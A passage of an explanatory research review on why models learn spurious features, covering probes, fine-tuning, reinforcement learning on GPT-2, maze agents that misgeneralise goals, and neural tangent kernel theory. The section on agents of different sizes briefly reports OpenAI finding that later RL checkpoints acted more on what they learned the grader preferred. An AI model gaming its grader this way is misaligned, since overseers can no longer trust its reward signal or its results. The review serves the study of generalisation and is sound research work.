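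The overlap between MDL and the outcome is greatest for the intended feature. Its MDL reflects how many examples a model needs to tell sentences with both features from counterexamples, and the outcome reflects how many counterexamples a model needs to make much the same distinction. Some correlation between the two would be unsurprising whatever the pretrained model represented. But this overlap can't be the main explanation, because the intended feature's MDL predicted the outcome poorly by itself. The spurious feature's MDL was a better predictor, and it comes from a different task, telling counterexamples from sentences with neither feature.

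A weaker version of the objection still holds. A learning rate or other training setting that made one feature slow to learn could both raise that feature's MDL and reduce the model's use of it after fine-tuning. The correlations show that short fine-tuning runs on single features help predict the result of a run on both, but not that the result could be predicted from the pretrained representations alone. Showing that would require a measurement that leaves the model unchanged.

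Hermann and Lampinen made that kind of measurement on image networks. They drew objects in one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained linear decoders on the activations of untrained networks. Colour was the most decodable feature, then shape, then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50. After they trained the networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, colour was still more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture. Texture was harder to decode from one layer of AlexNet than it had been before training.

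This evidence has the right order in time, but it covers only two pairs of features and shows what a decoder can read, not what the network uses. Hermann and Lampinen measured use in a separate experiment, where each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half of the string carried the easy feature and the other half carried the hard one, the exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's predictivity from 50% to 100%. To test reliance on one feature, they made the other uninformative. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was 80% predictive, so ease outweighed a disadvantage of ten percentage points in predictivity.

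### Repeating the test on recent models

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used frozen probes on 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took facts the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. If Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra", fine-tuning taught the model to pair Paris with "crab". The training prompts never mentioned continents. They then asked the models about held-out places, such as Munich.

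A model can fit these training examples by using the continent or by memorising each place's label. Every model labelled its training places perfectly, but the models differed in how well they labelled other places. Within each model, a linear probe's accuracy before fine-tuning correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on held-out subjects after fine-tuning, across 70 relations. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus.

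The models' mistakes fit the same account. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, the researchers checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers for Munich. The wrong answer was in the probe's top three for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers. It was in the pretrained model's own top three for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Because the probe never changed the model, these results avoid the overlap in Lovering and colleagues' method. However, the continent was competing with memorisation, not with a second feature that could also apply to new places.

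*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* tested pairs of features against each other in 1,326 contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model released in 2025. The study gave each of 37 features a strength, a number fitted so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a classifier will follow. It fitted one set of strengths for linear probes on the frozen model and another for the fine-tuned model. The two sets were only weakly correlated, so a feature that wins in linear probes may lose in fine-tuning.

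Part of the disagreement seems to come from where the researchers read the activations. They also measured how far each feature shifts the frozen model's activations. Averaged over the whole passage, this shift had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the feature's strength in fine-tuning. At the last token, where the model is about to answer, the correlation was 0.85, so this measurement can predict fine-tuning well if it is taken at the right token.

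### Changing how easy a feature is

Something else, such as how often a feature occurred in pretraining, could explain these correlations by making the feature both easy to extract and likely to win. Lovering and colleagues suggested testing this directly by first training the model on an intermediate task to make a feature more extractable, then fine-tuning it on the ambiguous data.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) changed extractability in another way. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models), with about 2 million parameters, from scratch. The models learned invented facts, such as where a person was born, from sentences in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The test was whether a model could recall a one-language fact in the other language. The language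 of a sentence hints at the answer, because some cities appear more often in one language, but a model that stores facts separately for each language fails the test.

To vary how easy it was to identify the language, Blum and colleagues changed the text's format and left the facts alone.

- **Whole words:** the model received whole words as tokens, and the two languages shared none except names, places and years. Almost any token gave the language away.
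- **Letters in two cases:** the model received single characters, with one language in lower case and the other in capitals.
- **Letters in one case:** the model received single characters, all in lower case, so it had to combine many of them to identify the language.

Whatever share of the facts appeared in both languages, the models given both languages as letters in the same case transferred facts best. The comparison between the two character formats is the most informative because they use the same tokenizer and sentences, but it has a confound. Putting one language in capitals makes the language easier to detect, but it also removes the characters the two languages had in common, and shared characters alone might help a model learn shared representations. Another experiment partly addresses this by using versions where no single token revealed the language. In these, using more sentence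 templates made it harder to group sentences by language and substantially improved transfer, while ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

These are the best causal results of the group, but they come from training from scratch, and the language feature only partly predicted the answer. The experiments with Qwen3-1.7B also made features more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an egregious lie. This shifted the fine-tuned classifier's log-odds by about 3.7 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by about 40, but barely changed the frozen probe's answers. More intense text may be easier to classify, but it also differs in content, so this test is less clean than changing the letters.

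The same study found that when the instructions named the feature the fine-tuned model had been using less, the model shifted toward using it in most cases, even though its activations on the passage hardly changed. How easily a feature can be extracted from the text is evidently not the only influence on which feature a model uses.

### Extractability before and after training

Changing the training objective can also change how much a model relies on a feature. Some debiasing methods first train a weak model to capture a spurious feature, then use its predictions to reduce the main model's reliance on that feature. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, applied several of these methods to BERT and used a linear probe to measure how extractable the spurious feature was afterwards.

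In one experiment, the model had to decide whether one sentence implies another. The spurious feature was whether all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The compression score described earlier measures extractability, and a higher score means an easier feature. The last column gives accuracy on a conflict test, which uses sentence pairs like the one about the lawyer and the judge, where the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

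| Version of BERT | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on the conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53.2% to 75.3% |

The debiased models relied less on word overlap, yet a probe could extract it more easily from all of them. Mendelson and Belinkov compared extractability with robustness across seven combinations of dataset and spurious feature. The correlation was positive in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in the seventh (−0.26), though each covers only six to eight models. On another dataset, SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression than the ordinarily fine-tuned model but still did better on the conflict test, so greater extractability and greater robustness don't always go together. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods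 step by step made the spurious feature steadily more extractable.

Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability after fine-tuning, when it partly reflects what the model has learned, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict Lovering and colleagues', although it looks like the reverse. All the debiased models started from the same pretrained BERT, with the same compression of 1.9, so the training objective, not extractability before fine-tuning, explains why some relied on overlap less than others. A model may need to detect overlap to correct for it, which would explain why a less biased model can represent the bias more clearly, but Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test this.

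Removing information from a trained model is a more direct test of whether that information matters. *MultiContrievers* removed gender information from the representations of document retrieval models. Performance fell by 5 points on questions that depend on gender and stayed the same on others, so the models had been using the information. But the gap in performance between questions about men and questions about women did not shrink. By contrast, earlier work by Orgad and colleagues found that removing gender information from classifiers reduced their bias. A feature can therefore be easy to extract and useful to the model without causing the bias a researcher is studying.

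When comparing models of different sizes, it matters a lot whether the probe is applied before or after fine-tuning. If a spurious feature is easier to extract from a large fine-tuned model than from a small one, the large model might rely on the feature more, or it might have learned to detect the feature and discount it.

### Why these models give no size trend

The models that Lovering and colleagues compared differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, while BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides. T5 has separate networks for processing input and generating output, and the GloVe model is an LSTM without contextual pretraining. The models also learned from different text. T5-base, the version in the experiment, has about twice as many parameters as BERT-base but needed more counterexamples to learn the intended feature. Lovering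 and colleagues suspected that this was due to their setup rather than the model's size, because they had put a linear classifier on top of T5, which was pretrained to produce answers as text.

Pretraining can change which feature is easiest to learn, even when the architecture stays the same. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT but was pretrained on far more text. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) used MDL to compare how easily models learn three shortcuts for answering questions about a passage. On SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the easiest shortcut was usually the position of the answer. RoBERTa on SQuAD was an exception, perhaps because it learned to match words between question and passage better than BERT did. If RoBERTa had also been larger than BERT, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to size.

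The 11 models that Mehri and Schütze tested cover a wider range of sizes, but they come from several developers and differ in their training. The correlation was 0.92 in a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.90 in a 27-billion-parameter one, which suggests that linear readability predicts generalisation about equally well in both. It doesn't show that the same features are equally readable in both, because a larger model could have a much smaller ease gap, or a different order of features, and still produce the same correlation.

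## Reinforcement learning: goals that differ in how easy they are to detect

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model the right answer to every training example. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives only a score. A rule that earns most of the available reward can therefore persist for a long time, because the model may rarely try outputs that would earn more. Cruz and colleagues tested whether relative extractability still predicts which feature a model uses when it is trained this way.

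### Rewarding GPT-2 for the right sentiment

The experiments began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, already adapted to film reviews. Each prompt was the opening of a review, usually with a short added prefix, and the model wrote the next 48 tokens. In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature was an initial "A". "A film review:" has both features and "Movie review:" has neither.

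The model's job was to continue with positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and with negative text if it didn't. A separate classifier, M, scored how positive the prompt x and the continuation y were together:

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if x has the intended feature, and −M(x + y) if it doesn't

Cruz and colleagues rescaled this reward to lie between 0 and 1. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes better-than-expected outputs more likely while limiting how far each update moves the model. At first, every training prompt had both features or neither. They then made a share r of the prompts counterexamples, such as "A movie review:", and split the rest equally between prompts with both features and prompts with neither. Prompts with only the intended feature appeared only in tests.

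The table lists six tasks, with minimum description lengths averaged over five probe runs. The last column shows the counterexample rate at which the model earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

| Intended feature | Spurious feature | MDL(spurious) | MDL(intended) | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
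| High rating out of 10 | "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

Without counterexamples, average reward on the two kinds of conflict prompt rose with the ratio, and it did so again in a second set of four tasks about toxic text. This partly answers the objection that both the predictor and the outcome in Lovering and colleagues' experiment came from fine-tuning a classifier. In these tasks, the predictor came from training a classifier and the outcome from rewarding generated text, although both used the same kinds of prompt.

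There are only six tasks, and the two at the ends are mirror images. Cruz and colleagues designed the space-counting feature to be practically impossible to extract, so those two tasks mostly show that a model uses the feature it can detect. Only the middle four show whether a moderate difference in ease of detection matters. Two of those, the rating and "film" tasks, have ratios of 0.57 and 0.65, each with a spread of about 0.05 across probe runs, so their order is uncertain.

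They also ran a cleaner test with a transformer of 15 million parameters, using the same four feature pairs that Lovering and colleagues had used with an LSTM. The model read ten digits and wrote five, and it was rewarded for an increasing sequence if the input had the intended feature and a decreasing one otherwise. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1 and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2, the ratio was 1.01, and the model earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward at a counterexample rate of 0.1. When the intended feature was matching first and last digits, the ratio was 0.29, and the model never earned high reward on the conflict prompts at that rate. Lovering and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.001 for the same pair, but they used 50,000 possible numbers instead of ten digits.

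### Discarded runs and the hardest task

Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They argue that training had not converged in these runs and that practitioners would also reject such models. But the filter discards failed models that always write positive text and keeps those that always write negative text. The next table gives the reward each simple policy would earn on each kind of prompt.

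| Policy | Both features | Neither | Spurious only | Intended only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the intended feature | high | high | high | high |
| Follow the spurious feature | high | high | low | low |
| Write positive text only if both are present | high | high | high | low |
| Always write negative text | low | high | high | low |

On the task with the hardest intended feature, counting spaces, reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when counterexamples were common. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Some arithmetic supports this, assuming each prompt earns either full reward or none. If a share r of the training prompts are counterexamples, following the dash is right on the remaining 1 − r. Always writing negative text is right on all the counterexamples and half of the other prompts, a total share of (1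 + r)/2, so it does better once r exceeds one third. At r = 0.5, it is right 75% of the time, against 50% for following the dash.

This makes the 50% figure in the first table doubtful. A model that always writes negative text earns high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, without counting spaces. The figure probably marks the point where the model stopped relying on the dash, and it is a poor measure of how much evidence the model would need to learn the intended feature. The 1% and 5% figures are more informative, since the drop occurred only on the hardest task.

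In the rating task, adding counterexamples raised reward on prompts with only the intended feature, but in the other tasks it mostly did not. As in the supervised experiments, counterexamples don't rule out a policy that requires both features.

### Colour and shape in a maze

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers measured how easy each feature was to extract. Most work on game agents skips this step, and the colour-and-shape mazes show what can go wrong without it. Langosco and colleagues placed the yellow line at random in its maze, so position gave no clue to the goal. In 102 test choices, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time. These choices exclude cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

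The agent saw each maze as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. In the largest mazes, 25 squares on a side, each square is only two or three pixels across. Some lines vanished, as described earlier, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the objects that remained visible covered only one to four coloured pixels. A line and a gem of that size can hardly differ in shape. In many levels the agent could detect colour but had almost no shape to detect, so its choice is weak evidence of which property it would favour if it could see both well.

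Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task so that both objects were always visible. They used five-by-five mazes without dead ends, and drew new lines and gems in colours whose red, green and blue channels were each either fully on or fully off. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

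The researchers checked capability separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took about 96, so a high average indicated that an agent was navigating poorly. They also measured how often agents hit an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

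In the test with the yellow gem and the red line, several of the 100 agents had no preference but were just as capable as the majority that chose the gem. Training only one agent could have produced either kind. When the test used a blue line, which shares no color channel with yellow, some agents lost capability.

### Channels instead of colours

Their explanation is that agents mostly find a yellow object through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on only one channel would see the test objects on a black background as follows.

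| Channel the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both objects | Sees only the gem |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both objects |

An agent that relies on the green channel will choose the gem over the red line because it can't detect the line. An observer would conclude that the agent prefers colour to shape. If the line is green instead, the agent can detect both objects and shape can decide the choice, so the agent may appear to prefer shape even though its goal hasn't changed.

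Several results fit this account. Agents treated red and green lines very differently with the original textured backgrounds, which are not evenly spread across the three channels. With plain black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a choice between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, explaining 56% of the variation between agents.

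The rest of the variation needs another explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had learned something about shape as well as channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

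There is even less evidence that agents trained on a white line prefer colour. White uses all three colour channels and yellow uses two, so a white gem matches the goal's colour exactly, while a yellow line matches its shape and two of its channels. Only one of 512 such agents combined high capability with a strong preference for the white gem.

More generally, the format of the input helps determine which feature is easy to detect. A network can detect colour from the three channel values at a single pixel, but to detect shape it has to compare neighbouring pixels. Colour would have been hard or impossible to use in greyscale images, and shape would have been easier to detect in larger images. The agent's apparent preference for colour may therefore reflect the image format and the network's first layers more than any goal the agent has.

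### Larger objects reverse the result

In a newer maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave agents larger images, 128 by 128 pixels, in which each maze square was 16 pixels across. Red and blue objects each used a single colour channel, which removed the ambiguity of yellow. The researchers trained agents on objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, then offered every agent each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times. Shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original maze result.

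The average hides large differences between individual features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model that captures this pattern. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros recording an object's features, and let K be a table of numbers for how strongly training on one feature carries over to another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on object a, the model gives object b the value

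V(b) = (φ_b · K φ_a) / (τ φ_a · K φ_a)

where τ is a constant reflecting how imperfectly agents pursue their training goal. The agent is more likely to choose the object with the higher value. The denominator is the same for every test object, so only the numerator affects the ranking. To find it, one adds the entries of K for each pairing of a feature of b with a feature of a. These are the sums from the fitted table:

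| Trained on | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 7.9 | Red plus: 3.7 | Shape |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 3.6 | Red plus: 6.4 | Colour |

The entry linking a feature to itself acts as that feature's learning rate, and is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red is thus weaker than crosses but stronger than diamonds, which a general ranking of shape against colour would not show.

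These numbers come from the agents' choices, much like the strengths in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. They summarise which features the agents favoured, but they aren't independent evidence that those features were easier to extract. Black, for example, may have scored low because it predicted reward poorly, even if the network could detect it easily. The maze walls were black too, so finding something black didn't lead an agent to its goal. Each agent also had only one random seed, though the many combinations of colour and shape provide some repetition.

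### Reward and training history

How easily a feature can be detected is only part of what makes a goal easy to learn from reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way for keys it didn't need. Both objects were visible throughout. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because the agent succeeds at it more often than at opening chests, an advantage that a probe for keys and chests would not measure.

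Earlier training also affects which features an agent comes to value. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another. After training on red crosses, an agent that had first learned to pursue red diamonds valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Red already led it to the new goal, so training did little to teach it the shape. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences. A measurement of how easy features are for an untrained network would miss this effect too.

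*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with cheese always near the top right corner. It reports that several channels inside the network tracked the cheese, even though the agent often ignored it and went to the corner. The agent pursued different goals depending on the maze. Like the fine-tuned language models, it could represent a feature without using it.

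Designers can also give the agent more evidence against the unintended goal. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, agents found it more often in new mazes, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary to find training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, those are levels with the cheese far from the corner, so training concentrates on them. This increases the evidence against the easier goal but doesn't necessarily make the intended one easier to detect. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* reports that ordinary training needed 1–10% of levels to distinguish the two goals, while the adversarial method worked with as few as 0.001%.

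### Agents and models of different sizes

No published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to train agents or language models of several sizes while holding the relative difficulty of two goals fixed. Brown and Young used one network design, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the training method and the share of levels that distinguished the two goals. OpenAI varied the amount of training rather than the number of parameters, and found that later checkpoints from reinforcement learning acted on what they had learned the grader preferred more often than early ones did.

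Comparing the separate maze studies can't isolate the effect of network size, because the image resolution and colours also differed. The agents that favoured shape probably had the larger network. Brown and Young's network has 4.8 million parameters, and Langosco and colleagues' colour-and-shape agent was probably about the same size as their cheese-seeking network, which has 3.5 million. The parameter counts are also misleading, because about 98% of the parameters in Brown and Young's network belong to a single layer that combines the image features. Their network has only three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, while the cheese-seeking network has 15.

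Cruz and colleagues came closest to comparing model sizes. They repeated the sentiment tasks with GPT-2 large (about 774 million parameters) and again found that reward on conflict prompts rose with relative extractability. But hardware limits kept them from measuring MDL in the large model, so they plotted its rewards against the small model's ratios. The result suggests that the small model's ranking of tasks was roughly right for the large one. This is unsurprising, because the tasks at both ends of the ranking include a feature designed to be almost unreadable. The result can't show whether the difference in how easily the two features are extracted was smaller or larger in the large model.

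The missing measurements are two MDL values for each of the six tasks. If the large model earned more reward on the conflict prompts, those values would show whether its ease gaps had changed too.

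## Theory and synthetic data: the effect of width and depth

With synthetic data, an experimenter can choose how predictive and how extractable each feature is, then train networks of different shapes on the same examples. The drawback is that the networks in these experiments are mostly small and start from random weights.

Much of this research concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known 2020 demonstration in which Harshay Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs, with a 0 next to a car in one class and a 1 next to a truck in the other. Either half predicted the label perfectly, but every network relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph didn't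 change its answer. Larger networks behaved the same way. The 2026 study reports that the top-ranked components of what a network learns can still respond to the photograph, so the network may retain some information about it without using it.

This is evidence that size alone doesn't remove simplicity bias. It is weak evidence about whether size changes the ease gap, because a digit is so much easier to classify than a photograph that the gap could shrink a lot and the network would still rely on the digit.

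### Two features with adjustable ease

Hermann and colleagues made the difference in ease adjustable. They built each example in four steps.

1. Pick a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. For each feature, draw a number z from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on yμ. A larger μ puts more distance between the two classes.
3. Multiply z by the feature's amplification, α, and place the result along a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions.
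4. Add the two features' vectors to get the input.

A feature's predictivity is the chance that z has the same sign as y, which depends only on μ. A predictivity of 0.90 requires a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

Amplifying a feature makes it a larger part of the input but no more informative, since multiplying z by 64 doesn't change its sign. The equivalent in images is making an object bigger. When Hermann and colleagues drew the features as a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, an 18-layer image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive.

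The experiments also varied nesting, which passes a feature through a small random network before adding it to the input. The more layers this network has, the more computation a learner needs to recover the feature.

The two features were correlated within each class, so even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, would use both. For the predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 and the correlation of 0.6 in these experiments, it gives the intended feature about 2.5 times the weight of the spurious one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with this classifier. They tested the network and the classifier on a 30-by-30 grid of feature values and scored the reliance of each from −1 (only the intended feature) to 1 (only the spurious one). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. Unlike an ordinary conflict test, which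 counts any reliance on the spurious feature against the network, this measure counts only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's.

### What depth changed

The default network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hermann and colleagues' finding that the bias grows with depth comes from one kind of dataset. In it, the spurious feature was amplified 64 times as much as the intended one but was less predictive (0.85 against 0.90). They varied width in the same experiment but reported no trend for it.

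At a fixed width, a deeper network is also larger, so this is partly a result about size. But parameter count would be a poor summary of it. A network with eight layers of 128 units has about 128,000 weights, as does one with two layers of about 310 units. If depth matters and width doesn't, these two networks would have different biases.

The experiment also didn't test whether deeper networks learn complex features more easily, which is one reason size might help. It used no nesting, so both features were linear functions of the input and neither required extra layers. It therefore tested only whether deeper networks favour a strong signal over a weak one. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues amplified both features equally and nested the intended one more deeply. The networks preferred the less nested feature, but this experiment varied the data and not the network's shape.

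When the two features were equally predictive but differed 32-fold in amplification, networks with ReLU or tanh activations had a larger shortcut bias than linear networks, which have no activation function. The small bias of the linear networks is expected, because the optimal classifier for this dataset is linear and a linear network trained on squared error, as these were, converges toward it.

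### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks. The kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so it determines what the network will learn.

1. Split the kernel into eigenfunctions, which are patterns the network learns independently of each other. Each has an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.
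2. In a two-layer linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. If examples vary little within each class, it has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue.
3. In a two-layer ReLU network, replace the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation. It then has two such patterns. One changes sign when the input is reversed, and the other stays the same.
4. Multiply one feature's amplification by a factor b and measure the alignment between the network's old and new predictions. The alignment is 1 if the predictions have the same shape, whatever their size.
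5. Differentiate the alignment with respect to b for each feature, at b = 1. This gives each feature's sensitivity, ζ. The network favours the feature with the larger sensitivity.

In the linear network, rescaling a feature only makes the single pattern larger or smaller. The alignment stays at 1, so both sensitivities are zero and neither feature has an advantage. In the ReLU network, rescaling also changes the balance between the two patterns. The first eight derivatives are still the same size for both features. The ninth differs:

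|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

Here a is a feature's amplification and μ is its class separation. Only the middle bracket can be negative, so the network favours whichever feature has the larger product aμ. If two features are equally predictive, it always favours the more amplified one.

A network can favor the less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. For example, an intended feature with a predictivity of 0.90 has a separation of 1.28, and a spurious feature with a predictivity of 0.85 has a separation of 1.04. The network favors the intended feature when both are amplified equally, but favors the spurious one once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as large. The 64-fold difference in the depth experiment is far above this threshold.

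The theorem gives the direction of the preference, but the experiments are better evidence of its strength. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, so it is extremely small for modest changes. For two features with equal products, shrinking one by 10% lowers the alignment in the approximated kernel by only about 10⁻¹³. The proof also assumes that examples vary little within each class, while in the experiments the variance was 1 and the class centres were little more than 1 from zero.

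### Why the theorem has no size trend

The formula includes neither width nor depth. Its proof assumes a two-layer network and takes the width to infinity, so it can't be used to compare networks of different widths or depths. The infinite-width limit also removes two ways size could matter, because the network can't run out of units and its kernel stays fixed, which prevents it from learning new internal features during training.

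Adding layers doesn't produce a trend in linear networks either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, note that in the infinite-width limit a linear network's kernel is the dot product times a factor that depends on the number of layers. More layers therefore speed up the learning of every pattern by the same factor, so the order in which the network learns them stays the same. Deeper ReLU networks have differently shaped kernels, which Hermann and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

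Lim and colleagues also show that linear networks can favour a spurious feature when examples vary more within their groups. They model the data as clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the spurious feature. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final network gives the direction of cluster k a weight whose size is

w = πm / (S + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and S is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1 and compare a cluster containing 45% of the data with one containing 5%. If S is 0, both weights are 1. If S is 1, they are about 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence. This doesn't contradict the linear theorem, because the advantage comes from unequal numbers of examples and not from amplification. But it does mean that being linear is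 no general protection against spurious features.

Lim and colleagues' method of measuring how easily a network learns a feature may be more useful for studying model size. They take a real network's kernel and calculate how well the feature's labels align with the patterns that the network learns fastest. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on digits with a patch in the corner, this alignment rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels across. A researcher could make the same measurement on networks of many widths and depths before training them. Lim and colleagues didn't compare sizes, and they warn that the measure can miss a spurious feature if a stronger one dominates the true label.

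### Learning the easier feature first

The infinite-width limit describes which patterns a network learns fastest. Other theories address how learning one of the two features affects the other during training.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed the beginning of this process, when a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear one. The intended feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times the number of examples in the class. The spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times the number of examples in the class that have it, minus the number in the other class that do. If 950 of 1,000 examples in one class have the spurious feature and 50 of 1,000 in the other do, the difference is 900, so the spurious feature's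 contribution grows faster if its magnitude is more than about 5% greater than the intended feature's.

Yang and colleagues also found that, later in this early period, the network's output on most examples comes to depend almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature is much less noisy, relative to its magnitude, than the other feature. Their proof assumes that the network is somewhat wider than the number of input dimensions, but increasing the width further does not affect the main terms.

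Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied features that differ in complexity instead of magnitude. Each input was a string of +1s and −1s. Many of the features were parities, which are products of chosen entries in the string. Parities of more entries are harder to learn. The intended feature always gave the correct label, and the spurious one, computed from different entries, matched the label most of the time.

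A two-layer network with 100 units took longer to learn the intended feature when the spurious one was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the intended one caused a delay. Agreement had little effect up to a threshold, above which the delay grew sharply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network learned the intended feature perfectly even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in networks with more layers.

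The delay arises because the network learns from its errors, and once it can predict most labels from the spurious feature, those examples produce little error for it to learn from. Let q be the share of training examples in which the two features disagree. Unlike the counterexample rate, q includes examples that have only the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues calculated that after the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible, the gradient toward the intended one is 4q(1 − q) times what it would be if the features were unrelated. The gradient is therefore zero if the features never disagree.

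A network can learn two features one after the other or at the same time. With parities of 4 and 10 inputs, the network learned the simpler one first and the other much later. Qiu and colleagues then used staircase functions, which add up products of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on, so that learning the shorter products helps with the longer ones. With staircases of 7 and 14 inputs, the network learned both features at the same time. Simultaneous learning matters for debiasing methods that stop training early, because they assume the network has learned only the spurious feature by then.

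The network does not necessarily discard the spurious feature after learning the intended one. A linear classifier could still read the spurious feature from the last layer long afterwards when the two features agreed often, but the spurious feature gradually faded when they agreed only about 60% of the time. In the parity and staircase experiments, different units specialised in different features. This is one way a probe can detect a feature that the network hardly uses.

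### A proof for exclusive-or

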